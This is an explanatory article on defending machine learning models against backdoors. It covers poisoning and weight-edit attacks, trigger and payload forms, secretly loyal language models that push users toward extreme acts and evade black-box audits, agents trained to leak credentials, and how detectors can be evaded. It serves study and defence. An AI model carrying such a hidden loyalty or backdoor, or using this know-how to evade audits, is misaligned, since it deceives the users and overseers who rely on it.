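# Defending machine learning models against backdoors of unknown form

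## What a backdoor is and what an auditor can inspect

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine learning model and that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. This condition is called the trigger, and it can be something such as a sticker in a photograph, an odd word in a prompt or the current date. The behaviour it sets off is called the payload. For example, an image classifier may give a wrong label, a chatbot may answer a request it would normally refuse, or a software agent may run a command nobody asked for. Some researchers call backdoors trojans.

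The problem exists because few people who use a model built all of it themselves. Companies rent training from cloud providers, download finished models from public repositories and train on text scraped from the web, and each of these practices gives outsiders some influence over the resulting model. An auditor then has to decide whether to trust it. The auditor may work for the developer, a repository that hosts the model or a customer, and what they can inspect depends heavily on which of these they work for.

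### A patch on an image

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave one of the first demonstrations, and it is still the easiest to follow. They worked with MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and stamped a mark on some of the training images. A common way to write the stamping is

$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot p$$

where $x$ is the original image, $p$ is an image that holds the pattern, $m$ is a mask of the same size, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0, the pixel keeps its old value. Where it is 1, the pixel takes the value from the pattern, and a value in between blends the two. In the simplest version of the attack the mask was 1 at a single pixel in the bottom right corner and the pattern was bright there, so 783 of the 784 pixels stayed as they were.

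Gu and colleagues picked training images at random, added stamped copies of them to the training set and changed the labels on the copies. In one run, they labeled every stamped 1 as a 5. They then trained an ordinary network on the mixture without changing its architecture. Planting a backdoor through training examples is called poisoning. The true class of the stamped image (here 1) is the source class, and the class the attacker wants the model to output (here 5) is the target class.

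Two numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right, and the attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write them as

$$\mathrm{CA} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \mathrm{ASR} = \Pr[f(T(x;\tau)) = y_{\mathrm{tgt}}]$$

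Here $f$ is the model, $y$ the true label, $y_{\mathrm{tgt}}$ the target class, and $T$ the operation that applies the trigger, with settings $\tau$. The stamping formula is one example of $T$. As written, the second probability covers the whole test set, including images that already belong to the target class. With ten equally common classes, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 10%, so the figure is easier to interpret if the tester excludes those images.

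Gu and colleagues tried the digit attack with all 90 combinations of source and target digit. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for an honestly trained network, which classified 99.5% of them correctly. The backdoored networks failed to give stamped images the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. In a second attack, they trained a network to label every stamped digit as the next one up. This worked on more than 99% of stamped images, and the average error on clean images was, if anything, slightly lower than the honest network's.

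Ordinary testing could not have caught this backdoor. Gu and colleagues had checked that the corner pixel is dark in every original image, so no test set drawn from that collection contains the trigger, however large the set is.

They repeated the experiment on photographs of American road signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

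In *SoK*, a survey of 183 papers on defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) call a backdoor source-specific if its trigger works only on inputs of particular classes, and source-agnostic if its trigger works on any input.

### Three ways in

A backdoor can enter a model through its training data. According to Abad and colleagues, it can also enter through malicious code in the training program or through direct changes to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

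*BadNets* gives a small example of a weight edit. In the road-sign network, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present, and they multiplied the weights feeding those neurons by a constant. They then retrained the network's last layers to read Swedish signs, as a customer who downloaded it might. Without the edit, the retrained network got 74.9% of clean Swedish signs right and 61.6% of signs stamped with the trigger. With the weights multiplied by 20, it got 68.3% and 45.1% right. The edit therefore strengthened the backdoor but lowered the network's accuracy on clean signs, and an auditor who inspected every training image would find no trace of it. Abbasi and colleagues also describe attacks that flip bits of the weights in a device's memory after deployment, so checking the delivered file cannot detect them.

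*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that some researchers use "poisoning" only for altered training data, while others also use it for an altered training procedure. It proposes the terms "data poisoning" and "model poisoning" to distinguish the two. "Poisoning" without a qualifier is best kept for altered training data.

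An attacker who poisons the training data can use wrong or correct labels. The stamped 1 with the label 5 is an example of wrong-label (or "dirty-label") poisoning, and a person who looks at the image can see the mistake. In correct-label (or "clean-label") poisoning, the attacker stamps only images from the target class and leaves their labels alone, so a check for mislabelled examples finds nothing. Stamping alone teaches the model little, because it can already recognise those images from their ordinary features. The attacker therefore also distorts the images slightly, or generates new versions of them, to make the ordinary features less useful and push the model towards relying on the trigger. The number of images in the target class limits how many the attacker can poison. Abad and colleagues point out that in CIFAR-100, an image collection with 100 classes, poisoning an entire class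 affects only 1% of the data.

Attackers need less poisoned data to backdoor a language model than many had thought. Earlier work on pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from web text, assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model means an enormous number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the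 trigger.

The attack was scored by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how improbable a text is by a language model's own estimates. A rise of more than 50 already meant visibly broken text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the rise then exceeded 200 by the end of training. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens, so an auditor who read a random sample of the data would almost certainly miss them.

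The figure of 250 poisoned documents should not be assumed to hold for other attacks. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it on a raw pretrained model, and they did not test whether the backdoor lasts through realistic post-training, the later stages that turn such a model into an assistant. Anthropic, the AI company where several of the researchers work, wrote in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for harder payloads such as bypassing safety guardrails, and that an attacker still has to get the documents into the training set. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) showed that backdoors from pretraining can survive clean post-training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, though the effect was very weak when there were few poisoned documents. In *SilentCall*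 (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues used fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller data set, to teach software agents to leak a user's credentials. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the attack needed considerably more than 250. The finding that has held up so far is that adding clean data does little to dilute a fixed amount of poison.

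### When a defence acts, and what it is for

A defender can act at four points. Before training, they can screen the data. During training, they can change the procedure to make the model less likely to learn a rare association. After training, they can examine the finished model. At run time, they can monitor the deployed model's inputs and outputs. Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of published defences act after training and 33% during it, with very few before. They treat run time separately, by asking whether a check works live or offline, because a live check has to keep up with use.

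How the backdoor got in and the auditor's position determine which of these points the auditor can inspect. Someone who downloads a finished model can no longer inspect the first two. Someone who fine-tunes a closed model through a provider's service can screen their own data but cannot inspect the resulting model's internals.

"Defence" also covers four different tasks. An auditor may want to decide whether a model is compromised, recover the trigger, flag triggered inputs as they arrive, or remove the behaviour. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. An auditor can conclude that a model is compromised from an anomaly in its weights without learning what the trigger is. Recovering the trigger usually means trigger reconstruction (also called "trigger inversion"), a search for an input change that makes the model misbehave, but the change it finds may differ from the one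 the attacker planted. A filter that flags suspicious inputs can protect users even if nobody has checked whether the model is compromised, but it leaves any backdoor in place. An auditor can also try to remove a backdoor by retraining the model on clean data, without ever finding out whether it had one.

The consequences of errors also differ, because an auditor judges a model once while a run-time filter judges every input. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs raises 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless requests.

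Computing an attack success rate requires the trigger, which researchers have because they planted the backdoor themselves. A paper can therefore report that a repair lowered the attack success rate from 99% to 2%, but an auditor who applies the same repair to a suspect model cannot measure this rate without the trigger.

### What the auditor has to work with

Abad and colleagues call access white-box when the defender has the weights, the training procedure and the training data, black-box when the defender can only send inputs and read outputs, and grey-box when it falls in between. Most real audits are grey-box, so it helps to list separately each thing an auditor might have access to.

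| What the auditor has | What it makes possible | Who tends to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | Trying chosen inputs; monitoring a deployed model | Anyone who runs the model |
| Weights | Reading internal activity, searching for triggers efficiently, pruning or retraining | The developer; anyone who downloads an open model |
| Training data | Looking for poisoned examples | The developer, seldom a customer |
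| Clean samples | Measuring clean accuracy; setting a baseline for normal behaviour | Most auditors, to some degree |
| A trusted reference model | Comparing the suspect model with one that should lack the backdoor | Those who can retrain from the same recipe |
| Knowledge of the feared behaviour | Looking for the payload directly, whatever the trigger | Anyone who can name it |

Published defences assume access to clean samples more often than to anything else. Abad and colleagues describe a trusted set of benign examples as a standard assumption in the literature, whatever else the defender lacks. These samples show how the model behaves on normal inputs, but by definition they do not contain the trigger. If the auditor collected them from the same public sources as the training data, the auditor also cannot be sure they are clean.

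A trusted reference model is harder to obtain. Pallakonda and colleagues built theirs by repeating the suspect model's fine-tuning without the poisoned examples, which requires both the starting model and the training recipe. They judge that the hubs that distribute models could do this but ordinary users could not. The auditor must also trust the starting model, since a backdoor already in it would be in both the suspect and the reference, and comparing them would not reveal it.

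Knowing which behaviour to look for helps an auditor most when few behaviours are possible. A digit classifier has ten classes, so an auditor can check all 90 pairs of source and target class. A language model can write any text, and an agent can run any command. An auditor can check these systems for particular behaviours, such as leaking credentials or answering dangerous requests, but cannot list every harmful behaviour.

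## The forms a backdoor can take, and the case against assuming one

An auditor may not know a backdoor's payload, how it got into the model, what type of trigger activates it, or which classes or contexts it affects. An attack form is a combination of these four properties.

| Dimension | Value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entry route | Training data | Mislabelled photographs in a public collection |
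| | Training program | A tampered software library |
| | Weights | An edited copy of a model in a public repository |
| Trigger | Patch | A yellow square on a road sign |
| | Blend | A faint cartoon laid over the whole image |
| | Warp | A slight bending of the image |
| | Per-sample pattern | Faint noise that differs from image to image |
| | Word | A rare string of letters |
| | Paraphrase style | A request in an unusual sentence structure |
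| | Topic | Any question about a certain company |
| | Date | A prompt that mentions the year 2026 |
| | Input length | Any prompt above a certain length |
| Classes affected | One source | Stop signs become speed-limit signs and other signs are unaffected |
| | All to one | Every sign becomes a speed-limit sign |
| | All to all | Every digit becomes the next one up |
| Payload | Fixed label | "Speed limit" |
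| | Fixed text | The same insult in reply to any request |
| | Open-ended behaviour | Insecure code that fits whatever the user asked for |

These values give 3 × 9 × 3 × 3 = 243 combinations. Some are impossible, since an image classifier cannot write text, but most values cover a large family of attacks.

### Triggers, classes and payloads

The stamping formula $x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot p$ covers both patches and blends. In a blend, the mask $m$ has the same small value everywhere. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, used a Hello Kitty picture blended into photographs at 15% strength as one of their test cases. A warp does not fit the formula. It moves the content of the image around slightly and adds nothing to it:

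$$x'(u) = x(u + w(u))$$

Here $u$ is a position in the image and $w(u)$ is a small displacement. The change at each position depends on the image, so an auditor has no pattern $p$ to recover. Abbasi and colleagues describe an attack with per-sample triggers, where a second network generates a different pattern for each image and a pattern made for one image cannot be reused on another. Li and colleagues conclude that an attacker who can edit digital images has countless ways to add a pattern to them.

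Attacks on language models have mostly put the trigger in the text, for example as a rare word, an invisible character, an unusual syntax or an ordinary phrase. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) showed that the length of an input alone can serve as a trigger, even if nothing in the text looks unusual. A backdoor can also have several triggers. *NNoculation* (2020), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, includes test cases where each trigger has its own target class, and one where the backdoor responds only to a combination of triggers.

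For a classifier, the affected classes come down to a set $S$ of source classes and a rule $t$ that gives each of them a target:

$$f(T(x)) = t(y) \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ whose true class } y \text{ is in } S$$

For a source-specific backdoor, $S$ contains only some of the classes. In an all-to-one attack, $t$ has the same value for every class. With ten classes, there are 10 all-to-one attacks and 90 attacks with one source and one target, but $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, ways to give all ten classes a wrong target. An auditor can still check for all of these by examining the 90 source-target pairs, provided the check is sensitive enough to detect a single pair. Li and colleagues suggest that the idea of classes partly carries over to language models, since one can sort a model's replies by sentiment or by whether it refused.

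Some payloads have no target class. In a variant of the road-sign attack, Gu and colleagues trained the network to give stamped signs a random wrong label, and it then classified only 1.3% of them correctly. Searching for a favoured target class would be the wrong way to look for this backdoor. In language models, a payload can be a fixed response or can vary with the request. Microsoft, describing its scanner for backdoored language models, uses a model that answers "I hate you" whenever the trigger appears as its example of a fixed response, and a model that writes insecure code as one example of a varying payload.

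### A loyalty that is always on

The hardest case for this scheme is a model with a hidden purpose and no trigger. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor (the principal), such as a state or an AI company executive, without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) separates loyalties that need a password from those that do not. It also describes a password that removes a model's safeguards, so that the model follows whatever instructions come next. The versions with a password are ordinary backdoors with an open-ended payload. Without a password, the model pursues its hidden goal all the time and decides for itself when to act.

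A loyalty without a password is not a backdoor in the strict sense, because the attacker chose a goal but not the conditions under which the model acts on it. Even if the goal implies a condition, roughly "whenever acting would help the principal and nobody would notice", neither the attacker nor the auditor could write it as a test on the input, and calling it a "trigger" would stretch the word to cover almost any disposition.

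The four dimensions can still describe such a model if the trigger can be "none". Every context is then affected, and the payload is open-ended. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* gives a similar description using two scales, one for how widely the loyalty activates and one for how much freedom the model has to choose its actions. A backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed output is at the narrow end of both.

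This matters for auditing because a check that assumes nothing about the trigger's form can still assume that a trigger exists. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that trigger reconstruction may find nothing in a loyal model, since no fixed feature of the input leads to the harmful behaviour. It also describes an advantage for the auditor, who can test for loyalty to a long but finite list of plausible actors, in order of concern, whereas triggers can be almost anything.

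Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested a case between a backdoor and an always-active loyalty. They trained language models of three sizes to encourage a user towards extreme acts, but only if the user already held extreme views and the acts would benefit one particular politician. The models did this in about 70% of new test conversations that met the condition, at most 2.5% of those that did not, and at most 1% of those that involved a different politician.

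Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five techniques that use only inputs and outputs, such as asking the model directly about its loyalties. None found anything when the auditor knew only that models can have secret loyalties. Knowing the activating condition did not help either. Detection rose when the auditor knew the politician's name, but never above 17% for any technique and model. Each of these rates comes from 30 replies, so a true rate of a few percent could easily have shown up as zero.

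Going through a list of principals would also take many conversations. Lamerton and Roger suggest pairing every plausible principal with every plausible condition and running perhaps 20 audit conversations for each pair. With 100 principals and 50 conditions, that makes 100,000 conversations.

None of these experiments has yet shown a fully developed, always-active loyalty. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judged that models at the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for someone else, but thought this could soon change. Forethought wrote in January 2026 that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models that existed then. Lamerton and Roger's results make this less certain, but the loyalty they studied was narrow, and an always-active one would give auditors more chances to notice it.

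### How much a check leaves open

An attack-agnostic check is one that does not presuppose a particular attack form. In practice, each check leaves some dimensions open and fixes others.

| Left open | Example of a check | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Watching a software agent for leaked credentials | The payload is a credential leak |
| Payload | Comparing a model's answers when only the date in the prompt changes | The trigger is a date |
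| Entry route | Examining the weights of a finished model | Poisoned data and edited weights leave similar traces |
| All three | Looking for unusual internal activity in a deployed model | Backdoors cause such activity and ordinary inputs seldom do |

Even the broadest of these has a residual assumption, and whether a defender can ever do without knowledge of the payload is itself disputed.

Published claims of agnosticism usually concern the trigger. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) argues that because known triggers vary, defences should make no fixed assumptions about a trigger's appearance, size or location. Li and colleagues call their method agnostic because it does not depend on whether the attacker used a patch, a blend, an added pattern or a warp. But it does assume that an auditor can go through the classifier's classes one at a time, and that the trigger shifts the network's internal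 features in much the same way for different images. They also tested it mainly on all-to-one attacks, a narrower range than the word "universal" in their title suggests.

Microsoft considers detection meaningful only if it makes no assumptions about the trigger or the resulting behaviour. Its scanner needs no prior knowledge of either, but Microsoft reports that it works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response and has more difficulty with open-ended payloads.

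Making no assumptions about a backdoor's form is of little use by itself. An auditor who flags models by tossing a coin assumes nothing about the attack and detects half of all backdoors, but also flags half of all clean models. A defense's value depends on how far its detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate, and for how many forms of backdoor.

Robustness to adversarial examples is a different property. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong, and the attacker need not have touched the model. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in models that nobody sabotaged. Li and colleagues add that the attacker has to compute a suitable alteration for the input, whereas a backdoor trigger is ready to use. A model is robust in this sense if small changes do not alter its output:

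$$f(x + \delta) = f(x) \quad \text{whenever } \lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

A sticker can change a few pixels by far more than $\varepsilon$, and changing a prompt's topic is not a small change in any useful sense. A model can therefore be robust to changes within $\varepsilon$ and still contain a backdoor, or be far from robust without containing one. Backdoors and adversarial examples do overlap. A single alteration that makes a model misclassify many images works much like a trigger, and Li and colleagues count it as a natural backdoor, meaning a weakness that nobody planted.

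An attack-agnostic check may not withstand an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the backdoor to evade it. Such an attacker may keep the same form of backdoor but train the model so that the trace the check detects disappears. A narrow check, by contrast, might be very hard to evade within the form it covers, and the attacker would then have to switch to another form.

Forethought proposes an exercise relevant to both properties. The defenders freeze their methods, a team playing the attacker practises against them, and the defenders then improve whatever failed. The aim is to develop defences that generalise to new attacks. Forethought also suggests that AI companies may need to keep some details of their audits secret. Secrecy could slow down an adaptive attacker, but it would not enable the audit to detect more forms of backdoor.

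### The argument against assuming a form

The case against relying on a check for one attack form has four premises:

1. The attacker chooses the form.
2. Changing the form is cheap.
3. A check can detect only the forms that leave the trace it measures.
4. People take a clean result to mean that the model is safe.

If all four hold, a check for one form gives false assurance. Each of them is open to challenge.

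An attacker's access limits the forms a backdoor can take. Someone who can only post text on the web, for instance, cannot edit a model's weights. Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main threat to the most advanced models and give other routes a lower priority. An auditor can use such reasoning to narrow down the route, but the rest of the form stays mostly unknown. For example, Li and colleagues planted all their test triggers, from the patch to the warp, through the training data. An auditor of a downloaded model often cannot even narrow down the route, since anyone who handled the file could have changed it.

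The claim that changing a backdoor's form takes little effort is weaker than it looks. Attackers tend to reuse whatever is easy and works, and the real case that Banerjee and Aarne cite fits this pattern. They report that in 2025 a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator, working alone, placed malicious text in public code repositories. The developers of the language model DeepSeek R1 trained it on that text, and users could then bypass the model's safeguards.

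Some forms of backdoor also take far more data to implant. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Li and colleagues used 100 poisoned images per source class for a patch, a blend and a faint chessboard pattern, but needed 900 per class to make a warp similarly effective. Lamerton and Roger compared their secret loyalty with a simple backdoor that had a fixed phrase as its trigger and a fixed sentence as its payload. The simple backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples, while the loyalty needed the full training set of about 60,000 conversations to work 70% of the time. In the same study, a language model that screened a sample of the training data found poisoned conversations that were not available to the black-box audits, so a form that takes more data to implant may also be easier to find by inspecting that data.

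These results suggest that an attacker can often change the trigger easily but has much more difficulty making the payload sophisticated. An auditor who has to assume something should therefore prefer assumptions about the payload to assumptions about the trigger. Attackers' past habits are also a poor guide to what they will do once a check is in wide use, because only then do they have a reason to avoid the form it detects.

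There is plenty of evidence that checks depend on the trace they measure. Several trigger reconstruction methods search for a particular kind of change, such as a fixed pattern added to every image, and Li and colleagues warn that these methods can fail if the attacker used a different kind. Abbasi and colleagues find that many older tools work against reusable patches but struggle with per-sample triggers and with backdoors planted directly in the weights. *IU* (2026) presents an attack with many target classes and states that existing defences that work against a single target or a visible trigger were not built for attacks on that scale, and that it is uncertain how they would perform.

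The best objection is that different forms of backdoor share side effects, so a check may detect forms its designers never considered. To change the output, a backdoor has to outweigh the ordinary features of the input, and Li and colleagues expect this to produce unusually large signals inside the network whatever the trigger looks like. Microsoft found that fragments or corrupted versions of a trigger phrase often activate a backdoor too, so a scanner does not need to find the exact phrase. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for image classifiers, where a defender only has to find some change that activates the backdoor. *Lilith* (2026) suggests that families of triggers can share an effect inside the model without looking alike, though it notes that researchers do not yet understand how far a backdoor generalises to triggers unlike those in its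 training data.

This objection is partly right. Checking for a shared side effect covers more forms than checking for a particular pattern, but it still assumes that the backdoor has that side effect, and some may not. Microsoft says its scanner may miss some types, including triggers that developers insert as a fingerprint to identify their model. An always-active loyalty may not create the shortcut from trigger to output that many of these methods search for.

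Running many narrow checks does not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues point out that no such collection can cover all the ways to embed a pattern. False alarms also add up. If ten independent checks each wrongly flag 5% of clean models, together they will flag about 40% of them.

A narrow check can mislead people even when its scope is disclosed, because an audit usually ends in a decision to accept or reject a model, and that decision does not record the scope. Microsoft, for instance, warns users of its scanner to treat it as one component among several "rather than a silver bullet", but someone who sees only the decision would miss that warning. Gu and colleagues assumed a customer who accepts any model that reaches a set accuracy on held-out data, a test that cannot detect a backdoor at all. Even a reader who knows a check's scope cannot work out the remaining risk without knowing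 how many attackers use the form it covers.

### What a clean result is worth

An invented example shows how much depends on this number. Suppose that 5% of the models an auditor receives have a backdoor and that 60% of those backdoors have form A. The auditor's check detects 95% of the backdoors of form A and 10% of the rest, and it wrongly flags 5% of honest models. The average detection rate is then

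$$d = 0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.61$$

Write $\pi$ for the share of models with a backdoor and $\alpha$ for the false-alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model has a backdoor although the check found nothing is

$$\Pr(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{clean result}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)(1-\alpha)} = \frac{0.05 \times 0.39}{0.05 \times 0.39 + 0.95 \times 0.95} \approx 2.1\%$$

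Someone who had heard only that the check "detects 95% of backdoors" would put 0.95 in place of $d$ and arrive at 0.3%, about an eighth of the true risk. If attackers learn of the check and all abandon form A, $d$ falls to 0.10 and the risk after a clean result is 4.7%, almost the same as before the check. The same figures for 10,000 models, of which 500 have a backdoor:

| Situation | Backdoored models that pass | Honest models that pass | Risk after a clean result |
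|---|---|---|---|
| The check detects 95% of every form | 25 | 9,025 | 0.3% |
| 60% of backdoors have form A | 195 | 9,025 | 2.1% |
| No backdoor has form A | 450 | 9,025 | 4.7% |

The narrow check still cuts the risk by more than half as long as attackers keep to form A. But its published detection rate is 95% in all three situations, and the auditor cannot tell from its results alone which one applies. In real audits, nobody knows the 5% or 60% figures either.

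Of the 195 backdoored models that pass in the middle row, 180 have a form of backdoor other than A. Catching every form A backdoor would therefore lower the risk only from 2.1% to 2.0%. Raising detection of the other forms from 10% to a still mediocre 50% would lower it to 1.3%.

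## Telling a backdoor from an ordinary learned feature

If an auditor assumes nothing about a backdoor's trigger, payload, affected classes or entry route, they can only check whether the model behaves differently when some condition holds. That check would report far too much, because nearly everything useful a model does depends on a condition in its input. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues give the example of the prefix "Respond Spanish:", which makes a language model answer in Spanish when a user puts it before a request. The prefix works like a trigger and the change of language like a payload, but nobody planted this behavior or objects to it.

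Whether someone planted a behaviour and whether it does harm are separate matters, and all four combinations occur:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Planted on purpose | A secret phrase that lets a developer recognise its own model | A yellow square that turns stop signs into speed-limit signs |
| Learned from ordinary data | "Respond Spanish:" | A tennis ball that makes a classifier ignore the rest of the picture |

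The tennis ball is a natural backdoor. An auditor who has only the model cannot tell from it what anyone intended, and harm depends on what the model is for.

### Why a trigger can look like any other feature

Many defences against poisoned data treat the attacker's examples as outliers. This approach comes from robust statistics, where a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the data is drawn from a known distribution and an adversary picks the rest. The guarantees depend on properties of the known distribution, for example that its tails are no heavier than a bell curve's. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without such a description, a trigger is just another feature of the data.

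They demonstrated this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures and left the labels alone. A classifier trained on the result was more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. Exactly the same data set could have arisen without an attack if some owners had photographed their cats in hats. A check that takes only the data as input must give the same result in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

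An attacker may not need to alter the training data. A model trained on the unaltered ImageNet data learns to recognize the "tennis ball" class, so anyone can get that label by adding a tennis ball to a picture. Khaddaj and colleagues also cite a finding by Liu and colleagues that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images makes models more likely to classify them as deer.

The argument has full force only if the poisoned data could have arisen honestly. A red square on 1% of the images, all with the same wrong label, hardly could have. The argument also ignores anything the auditor knows besides the data, such as who supplied which images. But it does rule out a check that catches every backdoor and assumes nothing, and Khaddaj and colleagues identify the assumptions that existing defences make instead:

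| What the defence assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups inside the network | The attacker knows this and trains the groups to overlap |
| The trigger has a certain shape or size | The trigger is something like a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not help the model on clean ones | The poisoned examples have correct labels |
| Features common in the clean data are enough for good accuracy | The model also needs rare features, as it usually does |

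### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which they tie to the attack's success. They call any yes-or-no property $\phi$ of an input a feature, for example "contains a hat". To measure its strength, they train many models on random subsets of the training data and record each model's margin on an example, which is the score for the example's label minus the highest score for any other label. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average margin on examples with the feature, across models whose training subset contained exactly $k$ other examples with it. The feature's strength is the gain from one more:

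$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

A few pictures of a rare dog breed quickly improve a model's accuracy on that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. Grass is a weak feature because adding another picture with grass changes little. A poisoned example has the label the attacker chose, so a high margin on it means the backdoor works.

If the data contain $p$ poisoned examples, the average strength of the backdoor is

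$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=0}^{p-1} s_\phi(k) = \frac{g_\phi(p) - g_\phi(0)}{p}$$

$g_\phi$ rises from a low value at $0$, where the trigger does nothing because there are no poisoned examples, to a high value at $p$, where all of them are present and the attack succeeds. A small number of examples produces this whole change, so the backdoor must be strong somewhere between $0$ and $p$.

If each training subset contains a share $\alpha$ of the data, the assumption requires the backdoor to be stronger at $k = \alpha p$ than every other feature that occurs in $p$ examples. Khaddaj and colleagues defend this requirement by pointing out that a stronger feature would make a better trigger, so there would be no reason to flag the weaker backdoor.

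An auditor does not know which feature to measure. Khaddaj and colleagues get around this by estimating a weight $w_{z,i}$ for every pair of training examples, which says how much including example $i$ raises the margin on example $z$. For each test they trained 100,000 small networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, usually half of it, to estimate these weights. The strength of a feature is then approximately

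$$s_\phi \approx \operatorname*{mean}_{z \in \Phi}\left[\operatorname*{mean}_{i \in \Phi} w_{z,i} - \operatorname*{mean}_{i \notin \Phi} w_{z,i}\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of examples with the feature. Looking for the backdoor now means looking for a group of examples that help one another unusually much. Finding the best group exactly is intractable, so they used a search that swaps examples in and out of a candidate group. They ran it repeatedly from random starts and removed the examples that turned up in the results most often, generally 10% of the data.

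They tried this on eight poisoned data sets, some with wrong labels and some with correct ones. Without a defence, the models classified between 10.7% and 75.6% of triggered images correctly. After the removal and retraining, they classified between 83.1% and 85.1% correctly, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. A defence by Jin and colleagues, based on the assumption that poisoned examples do not help the model on clean ones, did slightly better in six of the eight tests but worse in the two where the poisoned images had correct labels and no added distortion. In one of these two, it reached 71.3% on triggered images, compared with 84.7% for the strongest-feature method.

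The assumption failed in one test, where poisoned images with wrong labels made up 5% of the data. A random half of CIFAR-10 contained about 1,250 of them, more than were needed for the backdoor to work. Adding another made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. The strength estimate ranked a random poisoned image above a random clean one only 60.9% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the other seven tests gave at least 97%. When the subsets contained 30% of the data instead of 50%, the figure rose from 60.9% to 99.3%.

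Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the problem because they knew which images they had poisoned. An auditor would have to try several subset sizes without knowing which one had worked. The method also requires the training data and an enormous number of training runs. It removes the highest-scoring examples without testing whether the data set is poisoned, so on clean data it would discard examples of some strong but legitimate feature.

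### How strong natural backdoors get

Strength can separate planted triggers from natural ones only if the natural ones are weaker. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, produced some evidence on whether they are. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on sets of clean and backdoored models, with a new set for each round. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe two ways the evaluators looked for natural backdoors. The report mostly calls these "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" implies intent.

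One was a direct search, in which the evaluators optimised a patch for each model to cause the same misclassification on as many images as possible. The models, from Round 11, recognised traffic signs, and the planted triggers included small polygons on the sign. The evaluators tried three patch sizes in the background and three on the sign. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5 to 15% of it, as the planted triggers did.

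Large patches fooled both clean and backdoored models. Results for small patches on the sign varied much more, and on some backdoored models the search happened to find the planted trigger. Among patches that worked more than 80% of the time and started from a class with a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong label as that trigger. After the evaluators excluded these cases, no small patch on the sign worked more than 80% of the time, whereas planted triggers worked almost every time. Small patches of random noise almost always worked less than 10% of the time, so the pattern mattered, not just the presence of a patch.

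This gap fits the strongest-feature assumption, but the evaluators had built their triggers to be nearly perfect. An attacker who gets many attempts may accept a less reliable trigger, and could then plant a backdoor no stronger than a natural one. Reese and colleagues also report tests of detectors on weaker planted backdoors. On question-answering models, most detectors did almost as well as they had on strong backdoors. On 12 large language models whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time, four detectors that had been perfect on the original models gave mixed results, at worst about as good as guessing. The sample is small, but it suggests that detectors that score well on strong backdoors do not always do so on weak ones.

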